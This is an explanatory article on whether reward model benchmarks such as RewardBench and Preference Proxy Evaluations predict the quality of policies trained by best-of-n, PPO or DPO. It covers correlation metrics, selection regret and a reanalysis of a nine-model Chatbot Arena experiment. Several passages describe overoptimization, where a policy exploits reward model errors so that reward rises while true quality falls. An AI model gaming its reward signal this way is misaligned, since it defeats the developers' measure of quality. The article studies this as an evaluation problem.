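# Validating reward model benchmarks against best-of-n and RLHF outcomes

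## What a reward model benchmark is supposed to predict

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people would prefer. Chatbot developers need one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. Trained on many such choices, the reward model can score any new response, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that score as its target. In the pipeline that Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. The language model being optimized is called the policy.

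A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of test items for ranking reward models before they are used. People who consult the ranking mostly want a reward model that will help them get a good policy. Validating a benchmark means testing by experiment whether its ranking predicts the quality of the resulting policies.

### From preferences to a score

The raw material is a set of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one the annotator chose. To get from choices to scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person picks response $y_1$ over $y_2$ for prompt $x$ as

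$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the observed choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of $\log(1 + e^{r(x,\,\text{rejected}) - r(x,\,\text{chosen})})$ over the pairs. The usual starting point is an existing language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number.

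The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding ten to every score for a given prompt changes none of the probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that pairwise data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward. A reward of 4.2 has meaning only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt, which is why benchmarks test comparisons.

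### Selecting and training with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change.

Training changes the weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an online algorithm: the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, and the cycle repeats with fresh responses from the updated policy. PPO limits the size of each update to keep training stable. The objective is

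$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

in which $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting policy, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far the one has moved from the other. The penalty is there because the policy may otherwise drift toward responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

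Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses. It rests on a rearrangement of the objective above, which expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses. Substituting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry loss gives an objective that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. If humans label the pairs, this requires no separate reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead used reward models to label the pairs for DPO. Each reward model scored a batch of responses from the starting policy, and the top-scoring response became "chosen" and a randomly drawn one "rejected".

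### What RewardBench measures

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions that splitting RLHF into reward learning and policy training lets developers evaluate the reward model in isolation. Until 2024, developers mostly did so on preference data left over from earlier projects, where annotators disagreed so often that reward models reached at most 60 to 70% accuracy. Several newer preference datasets had no test set.

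*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, March 2024) was the first general benchmark for reward models. Its core set has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the choice. The coding items pair a correct program with a buggy one, often differing by only a token or two. Most safety items pair a refusal with a harmful answer, but 250 use harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and for these the helpful answer should score higher. The remaining items cover ordinary chat, trick questions and mathematics.

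The reward model scores each response in an item, and the item counts as a win if the preferred response scores above every other. Ranking accuracy is the share of items won. With two responses per item, guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones in most of the benchmark, where guessing yields 25%.

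The first RewardBench came with a public leaderboard. In *RewardBench*, a blog post about the release, Pyatkin, Miranda and colleagues encouraged researchers to use the leaderboard to inform experimental design decisions in training language models. It was reasonable to hope that it could guide those decisions, but this was still untested in March 2024. The paper's conclusion called correlating the scores with usefulness in RLHF "a crucial next step".

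### Why accuracy is a stand-in

Frick and colleagues write that the ultimate test of a reward model is whether it leads to a good language model after RLHF. Ranking accuracy can fail to predict this for several reasons. Probably the most important is that optimization pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, while a benchmark only samples the reward model's errors.

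Suppose one response in a hundred contains a flaw, such as a confident invented citation, and a reward model wrongly scores flawed responses above all others. On a benchmark of pairs drawn from these responses, the flaw lowers accuracy by about one point. In best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model, the chance that at least one response has the flaw is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 15%, and a flawed response is selected whenever there is one. At n = 100, the chance is 63%. PPO can make this worse because each round of training makes flawed responses more common in the next. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is known as overoptimization.

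Benchmarks also differ from training in the responses being compared. Benchmark pairs often come from other language models, or from someone who deliberately spoiled a good answer, whereas in training the reward model has to distinguish between many similar responses from one policy. A reward model can be excellent at telling a strong chatbot from a weak one but poor at these finer distinctions.

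Ranking accuracy and best-of-n depend only on which response scores higher, but PPO also uses the size of the scores. Two reward models could rank every response identically, and so have the same accuracy, yet train different policies because one gives good and bad responses nearly equal scores. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's outputs affects how well it performs in RLHF. Accuracy should therefore be a closer proxy for best-of-n than for PPO.

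### The validation procedure

A validation study compares two orderings of the same reward models.

1. Score several reward models on the benchmark.
2. Produce one policy from each, by selection or by training, with everything else fixed: the starting policy, the prompts, the algorithm and its settings.
3. Measure the policies. Frick and colleagues had people vote on the answers; Malik and colleagues ran standard tests of skills such as mathematics and instruction following.
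4. Compare the order of the policies with the order of the benchmark scores.

The argument depends on step 2, because if only the reward model changes, then differences between the policies come from the reward model or from noise. In PPO, though, holding everything else fixed is not clear-cut, because doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect on the objective as halving the KL penalty. One fixed penalty may therefore suit some reward models and put others at a disadvantage. Malik and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem by reporting the best checkpoint over a range of settings.

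For step 4, researchers usually compute a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no relation of the kind measured) to 1 (exact agreement). Three such coefficients are in common use. Below, $x_i$ is the benchmark score of reward model $i$, $y_i$ is the measured quality of its policy, and $m$ is the number of reward models.

Pearson correlation measures how close the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie to a straight line:

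$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. Frick and colleagues and Malik and colleagues report their main results as Pearson correlations. The coefficient depends on the distances between scores, so one very bad reward model that trains a very bad policy can push it close to 1 even if the other models' benchmark scores are unrelated to how well their policies perform.

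Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. If there are no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between a reward model's benchmark rank and its policy's rank, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

Kendall correlation goes through all pairs of reward models and asks whether the benchmark and the policies put the pair in the same order. With $C$ pairs in agreement and $D$ in disagreement, and again no ties,

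$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

### A worked example

The table shows five hypothetical reward models, A to E, with benchmark accuracies from 80 down to 60. Each is used to train one policy from a starting policy that scores 54 on a downstream test. The last three columns give three possible outcomes.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Policy score if A trains the worst policy | Policy score if A trains a middling policy | Policy score if A trains the best policy |
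|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 52 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 75 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 59 | 59 | 53 |
| D | 65 | 55 | 53 | 59 |
| E | 60 | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| **Spearman** | | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Kendall** | | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Pearson** | | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| **Selection regret** | | 8 | 5 | 0 |

In the outcome where A trains the worst policy, A ranks first on the benchmark and fifth among the policies, a difference of 4. Each of the others ranks one place higher among the policies than on the benchmark, a difference of 1. The squared differences add up to 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 20)/(5 \times 24) = 0$. The correlation is zero even though the benchmark put B, C, D and E in the right order, because with only five reward models, one large error can cancel out the agreement on the other four.

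A benchmark can have a very high Spearman correlation with policy performance even if its top-ranked reward model trains the worst policy. This error lowers the correlation less when there are more reward models. If all the others are in perfect order, the correlation for $m$ reward models is $\rho = 1 - 6/(m+1)$. It would be 0.67 for 17 reward models, the number with which Malik and colleagues ran PPO, and 0.95 for 113, the number they tested with best-of-n.

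The bottom row of the table is there to catch this. Selection regret is the improvement lost by picking the reward model with the best benchmark score instead of the one that trains the best policy:

$$\text{selection regret} = \max_i y_i - y_{\text{top}}$$

where $y_{\text{top}}$ is the quality of the policy trained with the benchmark's top scorer. Compare the two outcomes with a Spearman correlation of 0.7. They contain the same five policy scores and have the same Kendall correlation. In one of them, a developer who trusts the benchmark and trains with A gains 1 point over the starting policy when 6 were on offer. In the other the developer gets all 6. The outcome with the bad choice even has the slightly higher Pearson correlation.

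The correlation is more useful for judging whether steady gains on the benchmark tend to produce better policies, while someone about to download the top entry should look at the regret. Regret is also more sensitive to noise, because it depends on only two policies and an error in measuring either one shifts it directly. It addresses a practical concern. Malik and colleagues warn that taking the highest scorer on a benchmark will not ensure a good model after RLHF, and Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and downstream results among top reward models.

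### Why validation often gets skipped

Comparing benchmark scores with RLHF outcomes requires training and evaluating a language model for each reward model, whereas running a reward model through a few thousand benchmark items requires no training. Lambert and colleagues had scored more than 80 models on RewardBench, and a full validation would have meant a training run for each. Frick and colleagues, who built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) around this kind of test, stopped at nine reward models because of the expense. Developers use benchmarks to avoid that expense, so those who most need a validated benchmark are poorly placed to validate one themselves.

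Best-of-n takes less compute to test than RLHF, because every reward model can score the same batch of responses. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from a single policy and had all 113 reward models choose among them.

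## Benchmark scores built from human votes and checkable answers

A single benchmark can offer dozens of scores, so anyone validating it first has to decide which to test. PPE, which Frick and colleagues released in October 2024, has seven metrics for each of seven categories of prompts with human votes, and five metrics for each of five tests with checkable answers. Each reward model therefore gets 49 + 25 = 74 scores, before any averaging. With only nine trained policies to compare them against, some of the 74 would match the order of the policies by luck, so it is safer to choose a score before seeing the outcomes.

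For all of these scores, Frick and colleagues used votes from ordinary users and automatic checks of correctness to decide which response was better. They avoided verdicts from another language model and answers deliberately made worse, since both can introduce biases of their own.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one answer or a tie. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these contests, weighting the sample so that 20 models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful, then kept 16,038 of the remaining contests, an average of 84 for each pair of models. The 20 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, were popular and strong in mid-2024. Most had gone through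 some form of RLHF, which Frick and colleagues expected would make the models' answers harder for a reward model to judge.

The prompts are in more than 121 languages, but 55% are in English, followed by Chinese and Russian at about 11% each. Overlapping labels mark 5,195 prompts as hard, 4,583 as instruction following and 2,564 as mathematics, so a developer can compute any metric on just one kind of prompt.

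The paper reports 6,120 voters for the preference set. It reports the same number for the later vote on the trained policies, where 12,190 votes divided by 6,120 users matches the reported average of 1.99 votes each. The figure for the preference set may therefore be a copying error.

### Answers that a program can check

The second part of PPE draws on five existing tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can verify). For each test, Frick and colleagues took up to 500 prompts and had a language model answer each one 32 times. They did this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The test's own checker then marked every answer right or wrong.

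A symbolic solver compared the MATH answers, so that equivalent forms such as 1¾ and 7/4 counted as the same. On MBPP-Plus, some models kept producing nearly identical programs, so Frick and colleagues asked them to explain each part of the code in comments, which made the answers longer and more varied.

They then removed prompts whose 32 answers were all correct or all wrong, because every reward model gets the same result on them. They also removed prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, with exceptions for benchmarks with "very few valid options". The standard rule therefore keeps prompts with 4 to 28 correct answers. The lower limit should remove lucky guesses, and the upper limit should remove prompts that are too easy. From the remaining prompts, they sampled 128 for each pair of model and benchmark where possible, which gave 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

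The filter's upper limit removes prompts with one to three wrong answers out of 32, but a reward model that overrates a rare flaw does its damage on prompts like these, where the policy is nearly always right. The lower limit doesn't catch every lucky guess either. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing is right a quarter of the time, well above the 10% limit. This may be part of the reason why the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues later used for training all score between 53% and 59% on GPQA, close to a coin toss.

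### Agreement with individual votes and with rankings

The simplest metric for the votes is ranking accuracy, which PPE computes after leaving out ties. Each vote also records which two language models wrote the answers, so PPE can use the reward model's choices to calculate how often each language model wins and rank all 20. It compares this ranking with the users' ranking using Spearman and Kendall correlations. Another metric, row-wise Pearson correlation, takes one language model at a time and compares its win rates against the other 19 according to the reward model with those from the users' votes.

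Accuracy on individual votes can be a poor indicator of how well a reward model ranks language models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agrees with only 56.6% of votes, the lowest accuracy in the table, but its ranking of the language models has a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the users' ranking. A baseline that favors the longer answer has higher accuracy, 59.8%, but a correlation of only 0.34. This is probably because each language model appears in about 1,600 contests, enough for random errors to mostly cancel out and a weak signal to put the models in order, while errors that always favor wordy models still distort the ranking.

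LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests accuracy for tasks that rank individual responses, such as training, and Spearman correlation for tasks that rank models. This fits Frick and colleagues' own training experiment, where accuracy on the human votes best predicted how well the trained policies performed, and the two rank correlations hardly predicted it at all. Rankings can still help with diagnosis, because they can show which language models a reward model overrates, and accuracy alone would not. *CHARM* (2025) compared the average scores that five reward models gave to various language models with those models' Chatbot Arena ratings, and found that reward models systematically overrate certain language models.

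### How sure the ranking is

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces three further metrics for judging language model benchmarks, all of which take account of uncertainty. They rely on bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the test items at random with replacement and recomputes every language model's score. The spread of each model's scores gives its confidence interval.

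**Separability** is the share of pairs of language models whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Two benchmarks can have similar rank correlations but very different separability. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 93% for their own Arena-Hard-Auto and 90% for the older MT-Bench, but Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87% of the pairs and MT-Bench 23%.

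**Confidence agreement** is the average score over all pairs, where a pair scores +1 if the benchmark and the human ranking both separate it and agree on the order, −1 if both separate it and disagree, and 0 if either can't separate it. PPE's published figures can't follow this definition exactly, because confidence agreement could then never exceed separability. Athene-RM-70B has a confidence agreement of 94% but a separability of 85%, and on the Spanish prompts, one GPT-4o judge separates no pairs but has a confidence agreement of 100%. The calculation presumably leaves out some of the pairs that aren't separated, or counts them differently.

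**The Brier score** penalizes misplaced confidence:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\{i,j\}} \big(\hat{P}_{ij} - O_{ij}\big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $\hat{P}_{ij}$ is the bootstrap probability that language model $i$ scores below model $j$, and $O_{ij}$ is 1 if the users rank $i$ below $j$ and 0 otherwise. A lower Brier score is better. A prediction made with 90% probability has a squared error of 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. For a prediction made with 60% probability, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. Giving every pair 50% would produce a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the length baseline's 0.33.

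### Best-of-K curves

For the checkable answers, PPE can test selection itself. Take a random set $S_K$ of K answers to one prompt, let the reward model choose its favorite, and look up whether that answer is correct. (K plays the same role as n in best-of-n.) With $g(s) = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the curve is

$$\text{score}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} r(s)\big)\Big]$$

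averaged over prompts, for K from 1 to 32. A larger K makes it more likely that the set contains a correct answer, but also more likely that it contains a wrong answer the reward model overrates.

Suppose there are five answers to one prompt, two of them correct, and two hypothetical reward models U and V score them.

| Answer | Correct? | Score from U | Score from V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 3.1 | 1.7 |
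| 2 | yes | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | yes | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | no | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | no | −0.5 | −0.3 |

There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and both reward models get four of them right, so their accuracy is the same, 67%. Their curves are very different:

| K | U | V | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
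| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At K = 3, five answers form ten different sets, and six of those contain answer 1, which U wrongly ranks above all the others. In the other four sets U picks answer 2 or answer 3, both correct, so its score is 4/10. At K = 5 answer 1 is always present and U always fails. As K grows, U's score rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and then falls to zero, which is overoptimization on a single prompt. V's mistakes are lower in its ranking, where they matter less as K grows.

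PPE reduces each curve to three numbers. The maximum is the highest point, 0.50 for U and 1.00 for V, and says little about overoptimization because it ignores what happens after the peak. The end score is the value at the largest K (32 in PPE), here 0 and 1. The third is the error against the best available answer:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{32} \sum_{K=1}^{32} \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[\Big(g\big(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} r(s)\big) - \max_{s \in S_K} g(s)\Big)^2\Big]$$

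Because $g$ is always 0 or 1, the squared term equals 1 only when the set contains a correct answer but the reward model selects an incorrect one. The error is therefore the average probability of this happening. Averaged over K = 1 to 5 instead, the error is 0.50 for U and 0.14 for V.

Real reward models' curves also fall, but less steeply than U's. Averaged over the five tests on Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward's score falls from a maximum of 0.57 to 0.46 at the end of the curve, while Athene-RM-70B's falls only from 0.63 to 0.61. Frick and colleagues saw overoptimization with many reward models, particularly on MBPP-Plus.

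The last two metrics for this part of PPE don't involve K. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores above a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. PPE first rescales the reward model's scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, since raw rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. The other metric is ranking accuracy on five pairs of answers per prompt, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Frick and colleagues added it because language model judges, which they also wanted to test, can't easily compare 32 answers at once.

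### Votes or correctness

The main advantage of votes is that they come from real users with their own prompts, including requests for which no checker exists. But users reward style as well as substance, and much of the style they reward seems to be length. Always choosing the longer answer closes more than half the gap between chance (50%) and the 66.6% reached by Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model on the votes. If the users who judge the trained policies share these tastes, a benchmark built from votes can predict their judgments partly because it has the same bias.

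Checkable answers can be scored without relying on anyone's taste. They also resemble what a reward model scores in use, since they are 32 attempts by one language model, with the mistakes that model naturally makes. Developers can add any other test that has an automatic checker. But these tests cover only a few kinds of task and leave out advice, creative writing and tone. Frick and colleagues also had to assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

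The two can give quite different pictures of the same reward model. All figures below are ranking accuracies in percent.

| Reward model | Human votes | Mean of the five tests | MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 68 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 44 |
| Baseline favoring the longer answer | 59.8 | 46 | 31 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 49 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 74 |
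| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 59 |

On MBPP-Plus, where each pair has a working program and a broken one, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward give the broken program the higher score more than half the time. OffsetBias has the best MBPP-Plus accuracy of any reward model or judge in the paper's comparison, but it scores below the length baseline on the human votes.

The length baseline's 31% is also hard to reconcile with Frick and colleagues' description of the correctness signal as naturally unbiased by style. If the longer program is right only 31% of the time, a rule that always picks the shorter one would score about 69%, higher than everything in the comparison except OffsetBias. MBPP-Plus may partly measure whether a reward model gives high scores to long, heavily commented code.

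The overall agreement between the two kinds of score depends on which reward models are in the sample. For 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, the correlation between PPE's human preference and correctness scores was 0.93. For the nine that Frick and colleagues used for training, the correlation calculated from the published accuracies is about 0.7, but it falls slightly below zero when the strongest and weakest are excluded. The choice between votes and correctness therefore matters most when comparing reward models of middling quality, which the two scores rank differently.

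### PPE in 2025 and 2026

Frick and colleagues pointed out that they could collect new votes at any time, both to keep up with new language models and to limit the damage if test items leaked into training data. They do not appear to have published such an update. Their ICLR 2025 abstract lists the same 12 metrics and 12 domains, and Arena's website still carries their announcement with the 2024 counts. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) tests on the original 16,038 pairs and 2,555 prompts.

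Developers still use PPE. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *S2J* (2025) both treat the votes and the correctness set as standard tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* calls PPE reliable because its scores correlated with results after RLHF, but that evidence comes from nine reward models and one starting policy. Other papers use the data for new purposes. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses PPE to study ways to estimate a language model's human win rate from a limited number of labels, and counts ties as half-wins, whereas PPE's accuracy measure drops them. *CSPF* (2026) uses the votes as an out-of-distribution test for a method adapted on other Chatbot Arena votes, which is a fairly mild change of distribution.

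PPE thus tests a reward model released in 2026 on answers that language models wrote in 2024 or earlier. If the reward model is used to train a much stronger policy, it will have to score answers with different and probably subtler mistakes, which the benchmark does not contain.

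## Training policies and letting people vote on them

PPE's 74 scores are a cheaper substitute for training policies with reward models and having people vote on the answers. Frick and colleagues ran that experiment once, in September 2024, to find out which of the scores would have predicted its outcome. They trained nine policies, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users voted on the answers without knowing which reward model had been used.

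### Nine reward models and one recipe

The nine reward models were popular, fairly new and general-purpose, and they did well on RewardBench. Frick and colleagues expected such models to be the hardest to tell apart. The models ranged in size from 7 billion parameters (InternLM2-7B-Reward) to 340 billion (NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward). The starting policy was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that had already gone through preference training, which probably left less room for improvement.

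The training had four steps.

1. Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts. They took 7,000 from the 50,000 Chatbot Arena contests that also supplied PPE's human votes, and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH. The MMLU-Pro and MATH questions do not appear in PPE.
2. The starting policy answered every prompt 16 times, which gave 128,000 responses. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, varied from one response to the next to make the answers more diverse.
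3. Each reward model scored all the responses. For each prompt, its top-scoring response became "chosen", and the response at a randomly drawn rank became "rejected". The draw was the same for all nine, so if it came up as 9 for some prompt, every reward model's ninth-ranked response became the rejected one.
4. Each set of 8,000 pairs went into one DPO run, with identical settings throughout.

The nine training sets therefore share the same prompts and pool of responses, and differ only in how the reward models ranked 16 responses. The training doesn't use the size of the scores, so the experiment avoids PPO's problem of finding one KL penalty that suits every reward model. However, it can't show how much the size of the scores would matter in PPO.

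### Six days of votes

Voting ran from September 10 to 16. The nine trained policies competed with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, including the starting policy. The paper's text mentions 13 models, but its results table lists 12, and the reported average of 2,032 contests per model fits 12. Voters couldn't favor a particular developer because the site revealed names only after each vote and identified the trained policies only as "llama-3.1-8b-dpo-test" plus a number.

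Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 votes and converted them to Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Arena scores use the same scale as chess ratings. If one model is $d$ points ahead of another, the chance that a user prefers it is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to each model's lead or deficit against the starting policy.

| Reward model used, or unmodified model | Arena score | 95% interval | Win rate against the starting policy |
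|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, unmodified* | 1228 | 1218–1238 | 57% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 55% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 54% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 54% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 53% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 52% |
| *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting policy* | 1178 | 1168–1187 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 50% |
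| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 49% |
| *Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unmodified* | 1152 | 1143–1162 | 46% |

The best and worst of the nine trained policies are 44 points apart, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. For comparison, the unmodified 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 are only 50 points apart on the same votes. Training with Athene-RM-70B closed about three quarters of that gap.

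Each score has a margin of error of roughly 9 or 10 points either way. If the errors are independent, two scores must differ by about 13 points before chance in the voting becomes an unlikely explanation. By that standard, the two Athene models, InternLM2-7B-Reward and OffsetBias all improved the starting policy. ArmoRM probably did too, but chance could explain its 11-point gain.

The other four reward models left the policy 2 to 6 points below where it started. The intervals overlap almost completely, and a small gain is about as compatible with the votes as a small loss, so the data do not show that training with these four helped or harmed the policy.

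The intervals also reflect only random variation in the votes. A second DPO run with the same reward model and a different random seed would produce a slightly different policy, and with only one run per reward model, there is no way to know how different.

Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is more than 40 times as large as Athene-RM-8B, yet its policy scored 37 points lower. The two InternLM2 models allow a closer comparison because they come from the same developer. The 20B version has the higher mean accuracy on PPE's five tests with checkable answers, 63% against 60%, but its policy scored 31 points lower than the 7B version's.

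### Which scores predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues then correlated PPE's scores for the nine reward models with the Arena scores of the policies. In their analysis, accuracy on the human votes best predicted those Arena scores. Row-wise Pearson correlation, separability and confidence agreement had some predictive power, while the Spearman and Kendall correlations with the users' ranking of language models had almost none.

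They suggest that granularity explains this. DPO learns from a reward model's judgments of individual pairs, and accuracy also scores individual judgments, whereas a ranking of 20 language models averages over thousands of them. Individual results fit this explanation. OffsetBias has the lowest Spearman correlation of the nine reward models (0.69), but its policy scored 27 points higher than the policy for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which has the highest correlation (0.95).

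Among the tests with checkable answers, MATH was the most predictive. Across the five tests, ROC AUC predicted the votes better than the other metrics, including on tests where those metrics were uncorrelated with the outcome. Metrics taken from best-of-K curves did less well, which is a little surprising because every training pair contains the answer the reward model scored highest out of 16, and those curves measure how good the highest-scored answer is. Frick and colleagues suggest that the curves may matter more for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization than offline DPO.

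The paper's headline figure is a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between PPE and downstream performance. The strength of the correlation depends a good deal on which PPE score is used and on two of the nine reward models. The correlations below are calculated from the published accuracies and Arena scores.

| Accuracy measured on | All nine reward models | Without the two Athene models |
|---|---|---|
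| All human votes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Human votes on coding prompts | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| MATH | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Mean of the five tests with checkable answers | 0.60 | 0.29 |

On these figures, MATH accuracy predicted the outcome about as well as accuracy on the votes. With only nine reward models, the 0.04 gap is too small to be meaningful, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer votes over a good mathematics test.

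The second column matters because four of PPE's nine authors, including Frick, also worked on Athene. In a survey of benchmarks, *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Wang (2025) points out that it is unclear whether Athene-RM-70B's training data came from the same distribution as PPE's data. (Wang also has an interest, as the lead author of the paper on HelpSteer2, the dataset associated with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.) The voting was blind, so the connection can't have swayed the users. It's also quite possible that a reward model trained on preferences like those of Arena users produces policies that Arena users like. But in that case, PPE predicted the vote partly because the benchmark, the winning reward models and the voters all reflect the same tastes.

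Among the other seven, accuracy on the votes barely predicts how the policies rank. The most accurate, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 62.4%, produced no gain, while the policy trained with OffsetBias, second from the bottom at 59.1%, gained 22 points. Much of the evidence for the original result therefore comes from one family of reward models. The result could still be right, since dropping the two best performers from a sample of nine would weaken most correlations.

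Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's score in its weakest area predicted the votes better than its average score. They took six overlapping groups of prompts from the human votes: hard, easy, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and prompts where the two answers were similar. After putting the groups on a common scale, they summarized each reward model by its best group, its worst group, or something in between. For nearly every metric, the correlation rose as the summary moved toward the worst group, and for accuracy it peaked at 0.80. For example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranks third of the nine on all votes but sixth on mathematics prompts, and its policy finished sixth.

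They suggest that the policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. That makes more sense for PPO than for this experiment, where the policy never produced new responses for the reward model to score. A simpler possibility is that a reward model that is bad at mathematics mislabels the mathematics pairs. The peak of 0.80 is probably somewhat too high, since it is the highest point on a curve fitted to the same nine outcomes. Still, the pattern held for every metric except separability, and checking the worst category before choosing a reward model takes no extra work.

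### The reward models at the top of RewardBench

RewardBench was the leaderboard most developers would have consulted in September 2024, but its scores were negatively correlated with the votes among these reward models. The table covers eight of the nine models. Nemotron's RewardBench score comes from a copy of the leaderboard published by Klu (2024), Athene-RM-8B's from *WildReward* (2026), and the rest from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The table omits Athene-RM-70B because none of these sources gives a score for it.

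| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 (later version, v0.2) | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1172 |
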